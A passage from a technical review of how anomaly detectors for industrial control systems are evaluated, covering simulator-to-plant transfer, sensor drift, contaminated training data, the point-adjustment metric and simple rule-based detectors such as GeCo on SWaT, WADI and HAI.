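Even if simulator scores do not predict plant scores, they might still predict which detectors will do best. To test this, Blakely gave each detector one score per process. He took the detector's median score over all severity levels of each disturbance, then the median of those results over the seven shared disturbances. He then compared the two rankings with Kendall's correlation. Without ties, this is the number of detector pairs in the same order on both processes, minus the number in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs.

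At the 0.1% budget, the correlation was 0.54, and about 22% of the pairs changed order. Both figures exclude one causal detector, which produced too few distinct scores to measure at such a strict budget.

A ranking can survive while recall collapses because the false-alarm budget ties the threshold to normal operation. Suppose a disturbance raises detector A's score by 5 units and detector B's by 4, and that normal scores follow a bell curve around zero. A 0.1% budget then puts the threshold 3.09 standard deviations above zero. With these invented numbers, recall depends on how much the normal scores vary:

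| Standard deviation of normal scores | Threshold | Recall, A | Recall, B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.09 | 97% | 82% |
| 2 | 6.18 | 28% | 14% |
| 5 | 15.45 | 2% | 1% |

A is better than B in every row, but both are of little use by the last row. Something similar may have happened on the sodium loop if its normal operation was noisier than the simulator's. However, the disturbances scale with each channel's range, which would offset some of the extra noise, and Blakely does not identify the cause.

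The evidence that rankings carry over is also weak. Blakely shuffled the detectors' names many times to see how often chance would produce the agreement he observed. The observed correlation, averaged over five false-alarm budgets, was 0.47, and about one shuffle in 41 gave a correlation at least that high. With level 2 alone, the average fell to 0.23, which about one shuffle in six matched or exceeded. He therefore claims a positive association, but not a statistically significant one.

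Even so, the agreement is much closer than in Hartung and colleagues' data. Spearman's correlation was 0.65 at the 0.1% budget, compared with about 0.1 across their 30 methods. Blakely suggests that their rankings changed because each process had its own faults. His data partly support this. The median Kendall correlation between rankings was 0.60 for the same disturbance on different processes, compared with 0.42 on the plant and 0.48 on the simulator for two different disturbances on the same process.

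If that pattern holds elsewhere, a detector's ranking depends more on the test attacks than on the plant. A simulator could then help an operator shortlist detectors, provided the simulated attacks resemble those the plant will face. The operator would still have to measure false alarms and recall on site.

### How much the comparison can show

Despite their low recall, the detectors may have flagged at least part of each attack. At one sample every 30 seconds, an hour-long disturbance has 120 samples. A detector with a recall of 0.12 would flag about 14 of them, and one with a recall of 0.02 would flag two or three, compared with an average of 0.12 false alarms in a normal hour. An operator who investigated every alarm might notice the disturbance in either case. But the flagged samples might all come near the end of a disturbance, or from only a few attacks. Blakely did not measure the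 share of disturbances that raised at least one alarm.

The comparison also cannot establish that simulation caused the lower scores, because a chemical process and a sodium loop differ in many other ways. Blakely narrowed the difference by disturbing only temperatures, pressures, flows, levels and the equipment that controls them, not the simulator's chemical composition readings. A stricter test would compare a plant with a simulation of that plant. *Digital Twin for Evaluating Detective Countermeasures in Smart Grid Cybersecurity* (2024) describes such a design, which runs attacks in a physical power grid laboratory and in its simulated copy, then gives both recordings to the same detectors.

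*FactoryNet* (2026) reports a matched comparison for robot arms. A model trained on simulated arms recognised which stage of a task a real arm was in roughly two-thirds as well as a model trained on real data. But the uncalibrated simulator provided no detectable fault signal on either of two real robots. After the researchers calibrated the simulated motor current, the model could detect one fault, an added payload. This makes it more plausible that simulation itself can cause a gap, although robot arms differ greatly from process plants and these models were trained on simulated data.

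The false-positive rates may be too low, because Blakely set the detectors' thresholds on their training data and tested them on periods included in those data. A detector in use would score new data, which might produce more false alarms. The bias could also differ between detector families, because a neural network can fit its training data more closely than a simple model. Blakely did not measure either effect.

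Blakely added all the disturbances, which were synthetic, to the recordings afterwards. On a running plant, a controller would respond to a false valve command, changing other readings. Without that response, a detector has one less clue, but the original deviation is also larger, so recall could be higher or lower than on a running plant. An adversary who adapts to the detector is a stronger threat than any tested here.

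### Startup and shutdown

Blakely divided the plant's record into 2,796 segments by operating state. Of these, 96.4% were steady, 3.4% were in transition, and none were startups or shutdowns. Hartung and colleagues removed startup and shutdown from their data, so neither study shows how detectors behave when a plant is changing state.

Blakely expects learned models to do better in those conditions, perhaps well enough to overtake the classical ones. Classical methods such as principal component analysis describe normal operation with one fixed set of relationships, which works while the plant runs steadily. Those relationships change during a startup, and a neural network could in principle learn a different pattern of normal behaviour for each stage.

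A learned detector needs enough examples to learn from, and these may be hard to get. Nuclear plants, for instance, run mostly at or near full power and have few recordings at other levels. *Extending Data-Driven Anomaly Detection Methods to Transient Power Conditions* (Farber, Al Rashdan and colleagues, 2023) says the current practice is to turn anomaly detectors off when power drops, which prevents false alarms but leaves the plant without anomaly detection.

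Farber and colleagues simulated this shortage with a system of masses and springs, using plenty of data from one operating mode and very little from another. Nonlinear methods, including neural networks, did poorly on nonlinear data unless they had a lot of data from the second mode. Linear methods had some success with much less data from that mode, apparently because some linear patterns held in both. A plant that starts up every day might record enough startups to train a neural network, but one that starts up once a year probably would not.

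## Benchmark recordings re-examined: drift and mixed attacks

The plant study in the previous section may understate false alarms because it tested detectors on normal periods they had trained on. The SWaT and WADI recordings allow a stricter check because their builders recorded normal operation first and the attacks on later days. But normal operation had changed by then, which is called drift. The attacks also differ so much in length and kind that a single score describes them badly.

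### Sensors that changed between recordings

In *DAICS*, Abdelaty, Doriguzzi-Corin and Siracusa (2020) found drift in both the SWaT and WADI datasets. Readings from AIT201, a water conductivity sensor in SWaT, ranged from 251 to 272 microsiemens per centimetre in the training recording but from 168 to 267 in the test recording. In WADI, one flow meter never exceeded 2.3 cubic metres an hour in training but reached 3.3 in the test. A detector trained only on normal data will tend to flag the later readings.

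The SWaT pump P102 is a backup that starts only when the main pump stops unexpectedly. It stayed in one state throughout the training recording, then entered a second state, also normal, in the test recording. A longer training recording would capture that second state only if the main pump stopped unexpectedly during it.

Researchers have handled these channels in different ways. *Anomaly Detection for Multivariate Time Series on Large-scale Fluid Handling Plant* (2022) left out a SWaT pump, one WADI sensor and AIT201. *Modeling Normal Is All You Need* (2026) kept such channels but capped extreme values at ten standard deviations. It describes one WADI channel that read zero for all 14 normal days and another that was recalibrated between the two recordings. It also dropped the first 2% of SWaT's normal recording, when the plant was warming up.

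Each choice is defensible, but as a result, two papers reporting scores on "SWaT" may have used different data. Leaving out a sensor can also hide an attack on it, and a plant could not know in advance which sensors to exclude.

### False alarms from an outdated reference

Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Detection Fail?*, measured how much drift degrades detection. They used the saved outputs of five normal-only detectors on SWaT, WADI and HAI, 15 detector-dataset pairs in all. Four of the detectors (GDN, FuSAGNet, TranAD and NSIBF) use neural networks. The fifth, GeCo, derives a model of the process from normal operation.

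All five produce residuals, which are usually the observed value minus the expected one. Residuals are rarely zero even in normal operation, so Shi and colleagues compared them with a normal reference, made up of the average μ and covariance Σ of the residuals in the training data. For a set of residuals r, they computed an "energy":

e = ½ (r − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (r − μ)

For a single sensor, the energy is half the squared distance of the residual from its average, measured in units of the normal spread. Suppose a level sensor's residuals average 0 mm in training with a spread of 2 mm and follow a bell curve. About 99% of normal readings then have an energy below 3.3, so 3.3 can serve as the alarm threshold. If a technician recalibrates the sensor so that it reads 20 mm higher, and the detector's prediction doesn't change, a typical normal reading has an energy of ½ × (20 / 2)² = 50. The alarm will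 stay on until someone changes the reference or the threshold.

On SWaT also, a threshold at the 99th percentile of the training data should flag about 1% of normal samples. It flagged 78.3–80.3% of them for the four neural detectors, but only 1.3% for GeCo.

The neural detectors also flagged 93–95% of attack samples, which would look excellent if only recall were reported. Three of the four had an AUC between 0.81 and 0.85, so AUC would not have revealed the problem either. Attack samples can score higher than normal ones even when nearly every sample is above the threshold.

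These false-positive rates come from applying the same scoring rule to every detector instead of using each detector's own, and the choice of rule affects the rates. On HAI, Shi and colleagues applied two rules to the same GDN residuals and set both thresholds to flag 0.5% of normal samples. On the test data, the energy score flagged 2.19% of normal samples and 72% of attack samples, while a rule modelled on GDN's own flagged 0.51% of normal samples and 38% of attack samples. The SWaT figures are therefore strong evidence that the neural detectors' residuals drifted, but weaker evidence about how many false alarms the original systems would raise.

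GeCo had a low rate on SWaT, but NSIBF did better on WADI, with an AUC of 0.886 compared with GeCo's 0.675. Shi and colleagues do not identify what physically changed in the plants or why GeCo was less affected.

### Whether to update the definition of normal

Detectors can adapt to drift by recalculating what counts as normal from recent data, but that data may contain an attack. Shi and colleagues refitted the reference every hour, using a 12-hour window that ended an hour earlier. SWaT contains an attack of about ten hours, long enough to fill most of that window, so the attack became the reference for normal. GDN's AUC fell from 0.814 to 0.771, and GeCo's from 0.887 to 0.518, barely better than chance.

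A guarded version of the updating pauses refitting while alarms are unusually frequent. It raised FuSAGNet's AUC to 0.920, compared with 0.709 with ordinary updating and 0.848 with no updating, but it did not help GeCo.

A plant could also keep the reference and recalculate only the threshold. The table compares these options on SWaT, and each cell gives recall first, then the false-positive rate.

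| Detector | Original reference and threshold | Original reference, recent threshold | Guarded update of the reference, recent threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDN | 93.3% / 79.6% | 16.4% / 10.4% | 35.1% / 1.3% |
| FuSAGNet | 94.6% / 79.2% | 19.5% / 2.0% | 71.2% / 1.4% |
| TranAD | 93.4% / 78.3% | 1.0% / 2.2% | 7.1% / 2.1% |
| NSIBF | 94.1% / 80.3% | 71.1% / 3.3% | 40.2% / 4.7% |
| GeCo | 68.8% / 1.3% | 16.2% / 0.7% | 5.2% / 1.2% |

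The best option differed by detector. NSIBF needed only a new threshold, FuSAGNet needed both a new threshold and a new reference, and GeCo performed far better without either. TranAD could not separate attacks from normal operation under any of the three options.

Shi and colleagues therefore designed a screen to decide when to update. It divides the test recording into one-hour blocks, takes the median energy in each block, and divides the median of those values by the energy expected if the reference still fits. A ratio below 3 means the reference should be kept, a ratio above 10 means an update should be considered, and anything in between is inconclusive. The screen uses no attack labels. It flagged seven of the 15 pairs for updating, and four of those improved when updated. It correctly indicated keeping the reference for the other eight, which all got worse when updated.

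| Policy | Mean AUC, all 15 pairs | Mean AUC, 12 pairs without GDN |
|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0.751 | 0.759 |
| Always update, with the guard | 0.759 | 0.747 |
| Update only where the screen advises it | 0.809 | 0.805 |

Shi and colleagues used the three GDN results to choose the cut-offs of 3 and 10, so the last column leaves those results out. The screen still did best in that column.

The evidence is narrower than the 15 pairs suggest, though. Nearly all the gain over never updating comes from three detectors on WADI, whose AUC rose by 0.20 to 0.34. For these three, the screen's result was more than 20 million, whereas a good fit would give about 1. A channel that never moved during training could explain this, because its normal spread is almost zero and any later movement looks enormous by comparison. If so, the screen mostly picked out one or two faulty channels, which an engineer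 could have found by plotting the data. No pair had a result between 1.94 and 62.5, so the cut-offs were not tested on borderline cases.

The screen also uses the whole test recording, including the attacks. An operator would have to decide whether to update during the first days of drift, with only part of that recording. A version that used only past data might work, but Shi and colleagues have not tested one. They did test the screen on short batches from the distillation plant in *NoBOOM*, with faults instead of attacks. Of the 17 recordings where the screen favored an update, results improved on five and got worse on eight.

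Other researchers have had better results with updating, and the length of the attacks may explain much of the difference. In *An Evaluation of Anomaly Detection and Diagnosis in Multivariate Time Series*, Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2021) found that scoring rules that adapt to recent data did better overall than fixed ones across seven datasets. On SWaT, their adaptive rule used a window of 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours. The longest attack in their version of the data lasted 28 minutes, which is too short to change the average much. They warn that adaptive scores can adapt to anomalies, and suspect that this happened on spacecraft data, where the typical anomaly was half as long as the window.

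*CANDI* (Kim, Mok and colleagues, 2026) updates a detector with flagged samples that resemble known false alarms, along with some samples it did not flag. With a strict threshold on SWaT, updating raised F1 from 0.29 to 0.75. Most of that gain probably came from removing false alarms, since AUC rose only from 0.83 to 0.89. On two recordings from computer servers, about 10% and 25% of the supposed false alarms were real anomalies, so the detector was learning to accept some events it should have caught. It still did better on both recordings than without updating.

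### Attacks in the training data

If the training recording for a normal-only detector contains an attack, the detector can learn that attack as normal. Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026) measured this effect on SWaT in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*. They trained 11 normal-only detectors on clean data, then retrained them after adding attack samples equal to 1%, 3%, 5% or 10% of the number of normal samples. They chose the attack samples either at random or by how close they were to the average normal state. In a third version, they instead added noise to some normal samples, which made little difference.

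The table shows nine of the detectors. The last column is the lowest F1 across all the kinds and amounts of contamination.

| Detector | What it uses to score a sample | F1, clean training data | F1, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent autoencoder | Error in rebuilding a 30-sample window | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| Local outlier factor | How isolated the sample is compared with its neighbours | 0.88 | 0.22 |
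| Angle-based detector | Variation in the angles to nearby samples | 0.87 | 0.20 |
| Autoencoder | Error in rebuilding one sample | 0.87 | 0.57 |
| Nearest neighbours | Distance to the fifth-closest training sample | 0.85 | 0.20 |
| One-class support vector machine | Position relative to a boundary around normal data | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Principal component analysis | Distance from the main patterns of variation | 0.81 | 0.77 |
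| Histogram method | How rare each reading is on its own | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Isolation forest | How easily random splits isolate the sample | 0.73 | 0.73 |

The five detectors that scored best on clean data lost the most. Four of them lost about half their F1 or more when the random attack samples numbered only 1% of the normal ones. At one sample a second, that is about 46 minutes of attack data among roughly 77 hours of normal operation.

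Five samples of an attack in the training data are enough to make the nearest-neighbour detector miss similar samples. It scores each sample by its distance to the fifth-closest training sample, so similar attack samples all have five close neighbours and score as normal. Principal component analysis fits broad patterns across all the data, which a few unusual samples affect less.

The experiment probably exaggerates how much contaminated training data hurts the detection of novel attacks. For most of the detectors, Ozbek and colleagues split SWaT at random, so a contaminating sample and a test sample could come from the same attack, recorded one second apart. The results are therefore good evidence that a detector will miss an attack whose earlier stages were in its training data, but weaker evidence that it would miss a different attack.

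The thresholds, however, came from clean, labelled data that included attacks, which few plants have. When Lian and Guerra-Manzanares added attack samples to training data, they measured more false alarms instead of more missed attacks, so whether such samples cause false alarms or missed attacks may depend on how the threshold is set.

### Many attacks under one label

The ten-hour attack on SWaT distorts recall even for detectors that never update. It accounts for about 70% of the attack samples that Shi and colleagues scored, so a detector that caught only this attack would have a recall of about 70% while missing every other attack in the dataset. Garg and colleagues seem to have left it out, since their longest SWaT attack lasted 28 minutes and attacks made up 4.65% of their test data, compared with about 12% in the data that Shi and colleagues used. Recall figures from these two versions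 cannot be compared with each other.

An average can hide a missed attack even when no single attack dominates the dataset. GDN's overall AUC on HAI was 0.890, but when Shi and colleagues calculated a separate AUC for each of 50 attack intervals, the results ranged from 0.247 to 0.999. In the worst interval, the detector gave the attack lower anomaly scores than most normal operation.

Kampourakis, Kampourakis and colleagues (2026), in *Between Zeros and Ones*, sorted attacks by what they look like in the process data. They cut SWaT, WADI and HAI into overlapping windows of 60 samples and measured five behaviours in each:

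- Drift is a steady trend, measured by the slope of a fitted line and how well the line fits. (Here the word describes a single window, not a change in normal operation.)
- A spike is the largest jump from one sample to the next.
- Oscillation is how often a reading changes direction.
- Repetition is how closely a signal matches itself 5 to 30 samples earlier.
- Switching is the number of times a valve, pump or other actuator changes state.

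They labelled each attack window with whichever behaviour stood out most from normal operation. The mix of behaviours differed considerably between datasets. The median spike score in attack windows was 2.15 on HAI, 0.14 on WADI and 0.03 on SWaT. SWaT's normal windows had a median of 0.22, so its typical attack window had less spiking than its typical normal one. A detector that looks for sudden changes would do badly there, as Blakely's change-point detector did on a frozen sensor. However, SWaT's medians for attack windows may largely reflect the one long attack that supplies most of those windows.

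Kampourakis and colleagues then trained a random forest twice on each dataset, first to separate attack windows from normal ones and then to classify the behaviour as well.

| Dataset | Macro-F1, attack or normal | Macro-F1, naming the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| SWaT | 85.44% | 37.84% |
| WADI | 85.21% | 42.92% |
| HAI | 76.67% | 58.01% |

A model can detect every attack and still fail at the harder task of naming the behaviour, so the fall on SWaT does not prove that the first score concealed missed attacks. For example, a test set might contain 900 normal windows, 90 with repetition and 10 with spikes. If a model flags all 100 attack windows and no normal ones, but labels every attack "repetition", its macro-F1 is 100% for separating attack windows from normal ones. With three classes, its F1 is 100% for normal, 95% for repetition and 0% for spikes, so its macro-F1 falls to 65%.

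The labels are also uncertain, because a window can show several behaviours at once but is given only one label. Two of the researchers checked 60 windows by eye and agreed with the software on 59, but they had designed the method themselves. They caution that the drop does not show that the simpler test hides detection failures.

The simpler test gave the more worrying result. Macro recall on SWaT, the average of recall on normal windows and recall on attack windows, was 79.47%. The model's high precision implies that its recall on normal windows was close to 100%, so it must have flagged only about 59% of attack windows. The same calculation gives about 55% on WADI and 43% on HAI. Breaking down the missed attack windows by the five behaviours would reveal much more about blind spots than asking the model to name the behaviours.

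In their November 2026 poster, Lenz and colleagues did report detection separately for each type of attack, using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. The best of their four detectors varied by technique (see the section on features). They suggest that operators could share reports of current attacks and each choose the detector that works best against those attacks.

The proposal depends on consistent labels, which proved hard to assign. "Physical breakdown of pump X", for example, fits both "denial of control" and "loss of view". The researchers applied six technique labels to only three attack scenarios. The proposal could help against attacks that other plants have already recognised, but it offers less protection against a technique nobody has reported. Lenz and colleagues also acknowledge that switching to a specialised detector might reduce detection of everything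 else.

### Point adjustment

Many researchers score detectors on these recordings with point adjustment, a rule that counts every sample in an attack as detected if the detector flags any one of them. *Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023) explains the reasoning that one correct alarm is enough for an operator to look at the data and find the whole anomaly. *Anomaly Detection for Multivariate Time Series on Large-scale Fluid Handling Plant* defends the rule as realistic for power, water and chemical plants, where what matters is whether the detector caught the problem, not how many times its score crossed the threshold.

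That aim is reasonable, but the rule does not achieve it. In a test with 9,000 normal samples and one attack of 1,000 samples, a detector that flags 1% of samples at random will flag, on average, 90 normal samples and 10 attack samples.

| | Without adjustment | With point adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 10 | 1,000 |
| False positives | 90 | 90 |
| Precision | 10% | 92% |
| Recall | 1% | 100% |
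| F1 | 0.02 | 0.96 |

The detector uses no information about the plant, and nine in ten of its alarms are false. Point adjustment turns its ten chance hits into 1,000 but still counts each false alarm once. The longer an attack lasts, the more detections a single hit adds and the more likely a random alarm is to fall inside it.

Garg and colleagues found the same effect on real recordings. They compared random scores with those from the best detector in their study, which used a separate simple autoencoder for each sensor. For each metric, they used the threshold that gave the highest value.

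| Metric | SWaT, random | SWaT, autoencoders | WADI, random | WADI, autoencoders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary F1 | 0.09 | 0.45 | 0.11 | 0.35 |
| Point-adjusted F1 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.961 | 0.957 |
| Composite F1 | 0.12 | 0.70 | 0.13 | 0.53 |

With point adjustment, random scores beat the autoencoders on both datasets. Garg and colleagues proposed the composite F1, which combines ordinary precision with the share of attacks detected at least once. It gives credit for a single correct alarm without treating the whole attack as flagged. In the invented example, it would be 0.18. One stricter version of point adjustment gives credit only if the detector flags at least a set percentage of the attack, and another only if it raises an alarm soon after the attack begins.

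Replacement metrics can still mislead if researchers choose which results to report. Lyu (2026), in *Did We Actually Fix It?*, tested several of them with random detectors on six general time-series collections. A single random attempt rarely came close to a real detector. The best of 41 attempts reached at least 90% of the best real detector's AUC on 60% of the series in the main collection, but met the same threshold for area under the precision-recall curve on only 8%. Each of those series has one anomaly, which makes AUC vary a lot by chance. SWaT has 36 attacks, but most of its attack samples come from one long attack, so its AUC may also vary more by chance than the number of attacks suggests.

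Point adjustment remains in use. *Detecting the Undetectable* (2026) reports point-adjusted F1 as one of three widely adopted metrics, but acknowledges that it can overestimate performance. High published scores on SWaT and WADI therefore mean little unless the paper gives the scoring rule. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-Series Anomaly Detection*, found that even without point adjustment, an untrained model performed about as well as existing methods.

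## Reviews of published detectors and tests of simpler ones

Some failures of learned detectors may come from research practices that could be changed, such as testing on a single dataset or building a neural network without first trying something simpler. Others may come from limits of learning itself. For example, a detector can't recognise an attack that doesn't affect anything it measures. Literature reviews can show how common these research practices are, and tests of simple detectors can show how much the complex ones add.

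### 609 papers and five problems

*On the Generalizability and Transferability of Industrial Intrusion Detection Research*, Wolsing's 2026 dissertation at RWTH Aachen University, counted these habits. In December 2022, the research team searched four databases for papers published by the end of 2021 that combined an industrial term, such as "SCADA", with a detection term, such as "anomaly detection". Of the 3,046 results, the team removed 1,484 duplicates, rejected 609 papers on their titles and abstracts and another 331 after closer reading, and could not obtain 13. The remaining papers, coincidentally also 609, each proposed a detector and tested it on industrial data.

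From these papers, and a closer reading of 61 detectors, Wolsing identifies five problems:

- Research on each industry and protocol is largely separate. The average detector in the closer reading was designed for 1.05 industries, and two groups independently proposed the same model of message order, one for water and one for gas.
- Evaluations are weak. Of the 609 papers, 509 used a single dataset. The average paper compared its detector with 0.5 others, although at least six earlier ones shared a dataset and a metric with it.
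- Methods are complex with little justification. Neural networks and other classifiers made up 38% of the 61 detectors, and Wolsing found no paper that had tested simple checks on their own.
- Researchers often write that their detector could work in other industries but rarely try it.
- Few papers help a plant choose which detector to install.

Outsiders could check very little of this work. Only a third of the papers used a public dataset, 21 clearly pointed to their code, and 157 gave no numerical scores. Access to data was improving, though, and by 2021 more than half of the datasets in use were public.

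Complex detectors add to the problem because they have many settings. Wolsing retrained TABOR, which combines timed automata with a Bayesian network, on SWaT with many settings. Its F1 ranged from 0.07 to 0.79, with a median of 0.15. A paper that reports only the best setting accurately shows what the method can do, but a plant without recorded attacks cannot find that setting. This sensitivity to settings may also help explain why Kus and colleagues could not reproduce four published detectors.

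Earlier reviews were too narrow to show these patterns. The largest review of detection methods that Wolsing lists is the 2022 survey by Umer and Jilani, which covered 80 papers. They searched systematically, but only for work with the keyword "machine learning". Their survey is a useful guide to how researchers applied machine learning, but it could hardly show whether a plant needed machine learning.

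The mapping study stops at 2021, so it describes the field as it was five years ago. One person did the detailed reading for consistency, so any errors of judgement would affect all the counts. The counts describe how researchers tested detectors and don't measure how many of those detectors would fail in a plant.

### A common format for different protocols

Wolsing tested whether the separation between industries was necessary. The Industrial Protocol Abstraction Layer (IPAL) is software that translates messages from different protocols into one format, so a detector doesn't have to be rewritten for each protocol. This works because industrial protocols mostly do the same three things: send out a new value, ask another device for a value, or tell it to do something. Of the 18 traffic detectors in the closer reading, 17 used no information specific to one protocol, and Wolsing could not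 tell whether the other one did.

Two traffic detectors were tested on recordings that their designers had not used. The first models the order of messages, and the second uses the average time between them. Both caught all the flooding in a power grid recording. On a second grid recording, with altered, injected and replayed messages, the order model caught 95% of attack messages and the timing model caught none. On a third recording, in which an attacker changed values inside Modbus messages, the timing model caught 98% and the order model caught none, because the sequence of messages stayed the same.

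Detectors had therefore been tied to particular protocols mostly out of habit, and a common format let them work across protocols. They still had blind spots, because those come from what each detector measures.

Process detectors adapted less well to different datasets. Seq2SeqNN, a neural network that predicts the next readings from recent ones, detected 75% of the attacks on SWaT but only 26% on HAI and 14% on BATADAL, a dataset of hourly readings modelled on a city's water network. Wolsing retrained each detector on each dataset and looked for suitable settings, so a detector moved between plants without retraining would probably do worse.

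### Four simple rules

Wolsing, Thiemt and colleagues (2022) asked in *Can Industrial Intrusion Detection Be SIMPLE?* whether process detectors need to be complex. They first reviewed 70 normal-only detectors that other researchers had tested on SWaT, WADI or HAI. All 70 relied on complex methods. Neural networks made up 63% of them, and 23% of the papers described detectors that required graphics processors. A few detectors also included a simple check, such as an alarm for readings outside the usual range, but none of their papers reported how that check performed alone.

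The researchers then designed four rules. Each one learns a lower and an upper limit from normal data, separately for every sensor or actuator, and widens the range by half its width on both sides. If a tank's level stayed between 500 and 800 mm in training, the width is 300 mm, so the limits become 350 and 950 mm. The rules differ in what they measure:

- MinMax uses the reading itself.
- Gradient uses the speed at which the reading changes.
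- Steadytime uses how long a channel keeps the same value. It applies only to channels with ten or fewer distinct values, such as valves and pumps.
- Histogram counts how often each value occurs in a sliding window about as long as one cycle of the process. It has the same restriction.

The table compares three complex detectors with a combination of the four rules that raises an alarm whenever any rule does. PASAD, the third complex detector, looks for changes in the structure of a sensor's readings. WDT is a dataset from another water distribution testbed. Each cell gives the share of attacks detected, then the number of false alarms.

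| Dataset | Four rules | Seq2SeqNN | TABOR | PASAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWaT | 75% / 23 | 72% / 37 | 67% / not given | 44% / 14 |
| WADI | 64% / 9 | 57% / 6 | 29% / 0 | 14% / 3 |
| WDT | 22% / 3 | 4% / 3 | 18% / 0 | 12% / 2 |
| HAI | 86% / 26 | 4% / 5 | 70% / 7 | 4% / 11 |

The rules detected the most attacks on every dataset. TABOR's 70% on HAI means little because TABOR flagged most of the recording. All four detectors did badly on WDT, partly because some of its attacks, such as network scans, did not affect the process.

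On SWaT, Wolsing and colleagues also compared the four rules with the published results of 12 complex detectors. The detectors caught an average of 25 of the 36 attacks, while the four rules caught 27 and MinMax alone caught 23. However, four of the 12 detectors caught more attacks than the rules, and the best two caught 32. This comparison leaves out false alarms.

Gradient shows how much the choice of metric matters. It caught 25 attacks but had an F1 of 0.01, because its alarms lasted only a moment and F1 counts every second of an attack. It also raised 64 false alarms on SWaT. The combination has only 23 false alarms because overlapping alarms from different rules merge and count as one.

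The SWaT result probably overstates how well the rules work. Wolsing and colleagues based them partly on attack patterns they had seen in the public datasets, such as readings that overshoot or freeze. They also left out seven of SWaT's 51 channels because those seven had drifted, which a plant could not have done in advance. The HAI result is more persuasive because the same rules worked on a very different process.

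### Equations learned from the process

Each of the four rules checks one channel on its own, so none can test whether a rising tank level is consistent with the flow into the tank. *GeCos Replacing Experts* (Wolsing, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) presents GeCo, a detector that learns such relationships as equations an engineer can read.

GeCo predicts each channel's next value from its current value and up to three other channels. It tries every combination of channels, once as a sum and once as a product. For each combination, it finds the coefficients that best fit the first 80% of the training data, and it keeps the equation with the smallest average squared error. For the raw water tank in SWaT, a version limited to two other channels found:

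next level = 1.0 × level + 0.192 × inflow − 0.197 × outflow + 0.009

The equation predicts that the tank's water level stays the same unless water flows in or out. With an inflow of 2.5 cubic metres an hour and no outflow, it predicts a rise of about 0.49 mm in the next second. GeCo was not given any information about which flow meters belonged to the tank.

A single prediction error is often just noise, so GeCo keeps a running total for each channel:

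new total = max(0, old total + |reading − prediction| − allowance)

The allowance is the average error in training plus one standard deviation, so ordinary errors tend to cancel out while repeated larger ones add up. GeCo raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold, which is the highest total in training multiplied by a safety factor. One attack on SWaT raised the reported tank level by 1 mm every second. Suppose the real level is steady, the allowance is 0.4 mm and the threshold is 9 mm (both invented). The total then grows by 0.6 mm a second and triggers an alarm after 15 seconds. The alarm also names the channel, so the operator knows where to start looking.

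The next table has the same format as the last, plus a column for GeCo's F1. "Invariant" is a detector that searches the training data for if-then statements that always hold. Each run of false positives at least a minute away from any attack counts as one false alarm.

| Dataset | GeCo, F1 | GeCo | Four rules | Invariant | Seq2SeqNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWaT | 0.86 | 86% / 4 | 75% / 18 | 86% / 182 | 75% / 36 |
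| WADI | 0.48 | 79% / 0 | 64% / 8 | 43% / 2 | 64% / 7 |
| HAI | 0.64 | 90% / 8 | 88% / 4 | 50% / 12 | 26% / 14 |
| BATADAL | 0.82 | 100% / 0 | 71% / 4 | 100% / 865 | 14% / 1 |

GeCo detected the most attacks on every dataset, although Invariant equalled it on two while raising far more false alarms. On SWaT, GeCo raised less than one false alarm a day. Shi and colleagues found that it flagged 1.3% of normal samples there, but the two figures are not directly comparable because they counted individual seconds and applied their own scoring rule.

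GeCo's lead over the four rules is smaller than its lead over the neural network. On HAI, GeCo caught 45 attacks and the rules caught 44, but GeCo raised twice as many false alarms.

Wolsing and colleagues also compared GeCo with rules written by experts, such as one requiring the flow meter behind an inlet valve to show a flow when the valve is open. They collected 63 such rules for SWaT from seven sources, then dropped 14 duplicates and 16 that raised many false alarms. The remaining 33 detected 53% of the attacks and raised three false alarms, while GeCo detected 86% and raised four. This is good evidence that GeCo can replace a collection of published rules, but weaker evidence about what a plant's own engineers could achieve, because the rules came from separate projects and nobody had designed them to cover the whole plant together. Designing such a set would be a lot of work, however.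 Wolsing and colleagues cite experts from Singapore's water agency who spent months trying to model SWaT and failed.

GeCo's readable equations seem to help operators. Six people from industry each used GeCo's output to examine three real attacks and one false alarm. They misread one of the 18 attack cases, but only three of the six recognised the false alarm.

GeCo's F1 also fell only modestly, by between 1 and 9 percentage points, when the researchers moved the first two attacks of each test recording into the training data and tested on the rest. This test resembles a novel attack on a plant more closely than Ozbek and colleagues' random split does.

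The equations are simple, but finding them can take a long time. GeCo tried 1.8 million combinations for SWaT, which took 15 hours on a machine with 128 processor threads. The search took 47 days for WADI, which has more than twice as many channels. An engineer could shorten the search by specifying which channels are related, but this might exclude an unexpected relationship.

### Lessons from running detectors at SWaT

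Researchers at SUTD, which houses SWaT, could test detectors on the working plant as well as on recordings. Raman, Ahmed and Mathur (2021) describe what they learned in a paper with the same main title as Umer and Jilani's survey, *Machine Learning for Intrusion Detection in Industrial Control Systems*.

Raman and colleagues began with a supervised neural network trained on normal operation and known attacks. It detected more than 99.93% of the known attacks with no false alarms, but it could not detect novel ones. They give no recall figure for the novel attacks, so this result supports Kus and colleagues' finding but adds little precision.

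Four detectors trained only on normal data could recognise novel attacks but raised too many false alarms. False alarms made up 35% of all alarms from nearest neighbours, 49% from an isolation forest, 56% from a one-class support vector machine and 64% from principal component analysis. Because these are shares of alarms, not false-positive rates, they would be higher in a plant where attacks were rarer.

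A third approach used a separate small neural network for each flow meter and level sensor to predict its next reading from past ones. The approach raised alarms based on a running total of the prediction errors, similar to GeCo's. It detected 99.91% of the anomalies on those sensors, with no false alarms, but it could not use relationships between components and did not work for valves and pumps.

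Knowledge of the plant's design helped detectors model those relationships. In one experiment, six autoencoders, each monitoring one stage of the plant, outperformed a single autoencoder monitoring all six. Two later detectors did even better by using the plant's engineering diagrams to group components for modeling.

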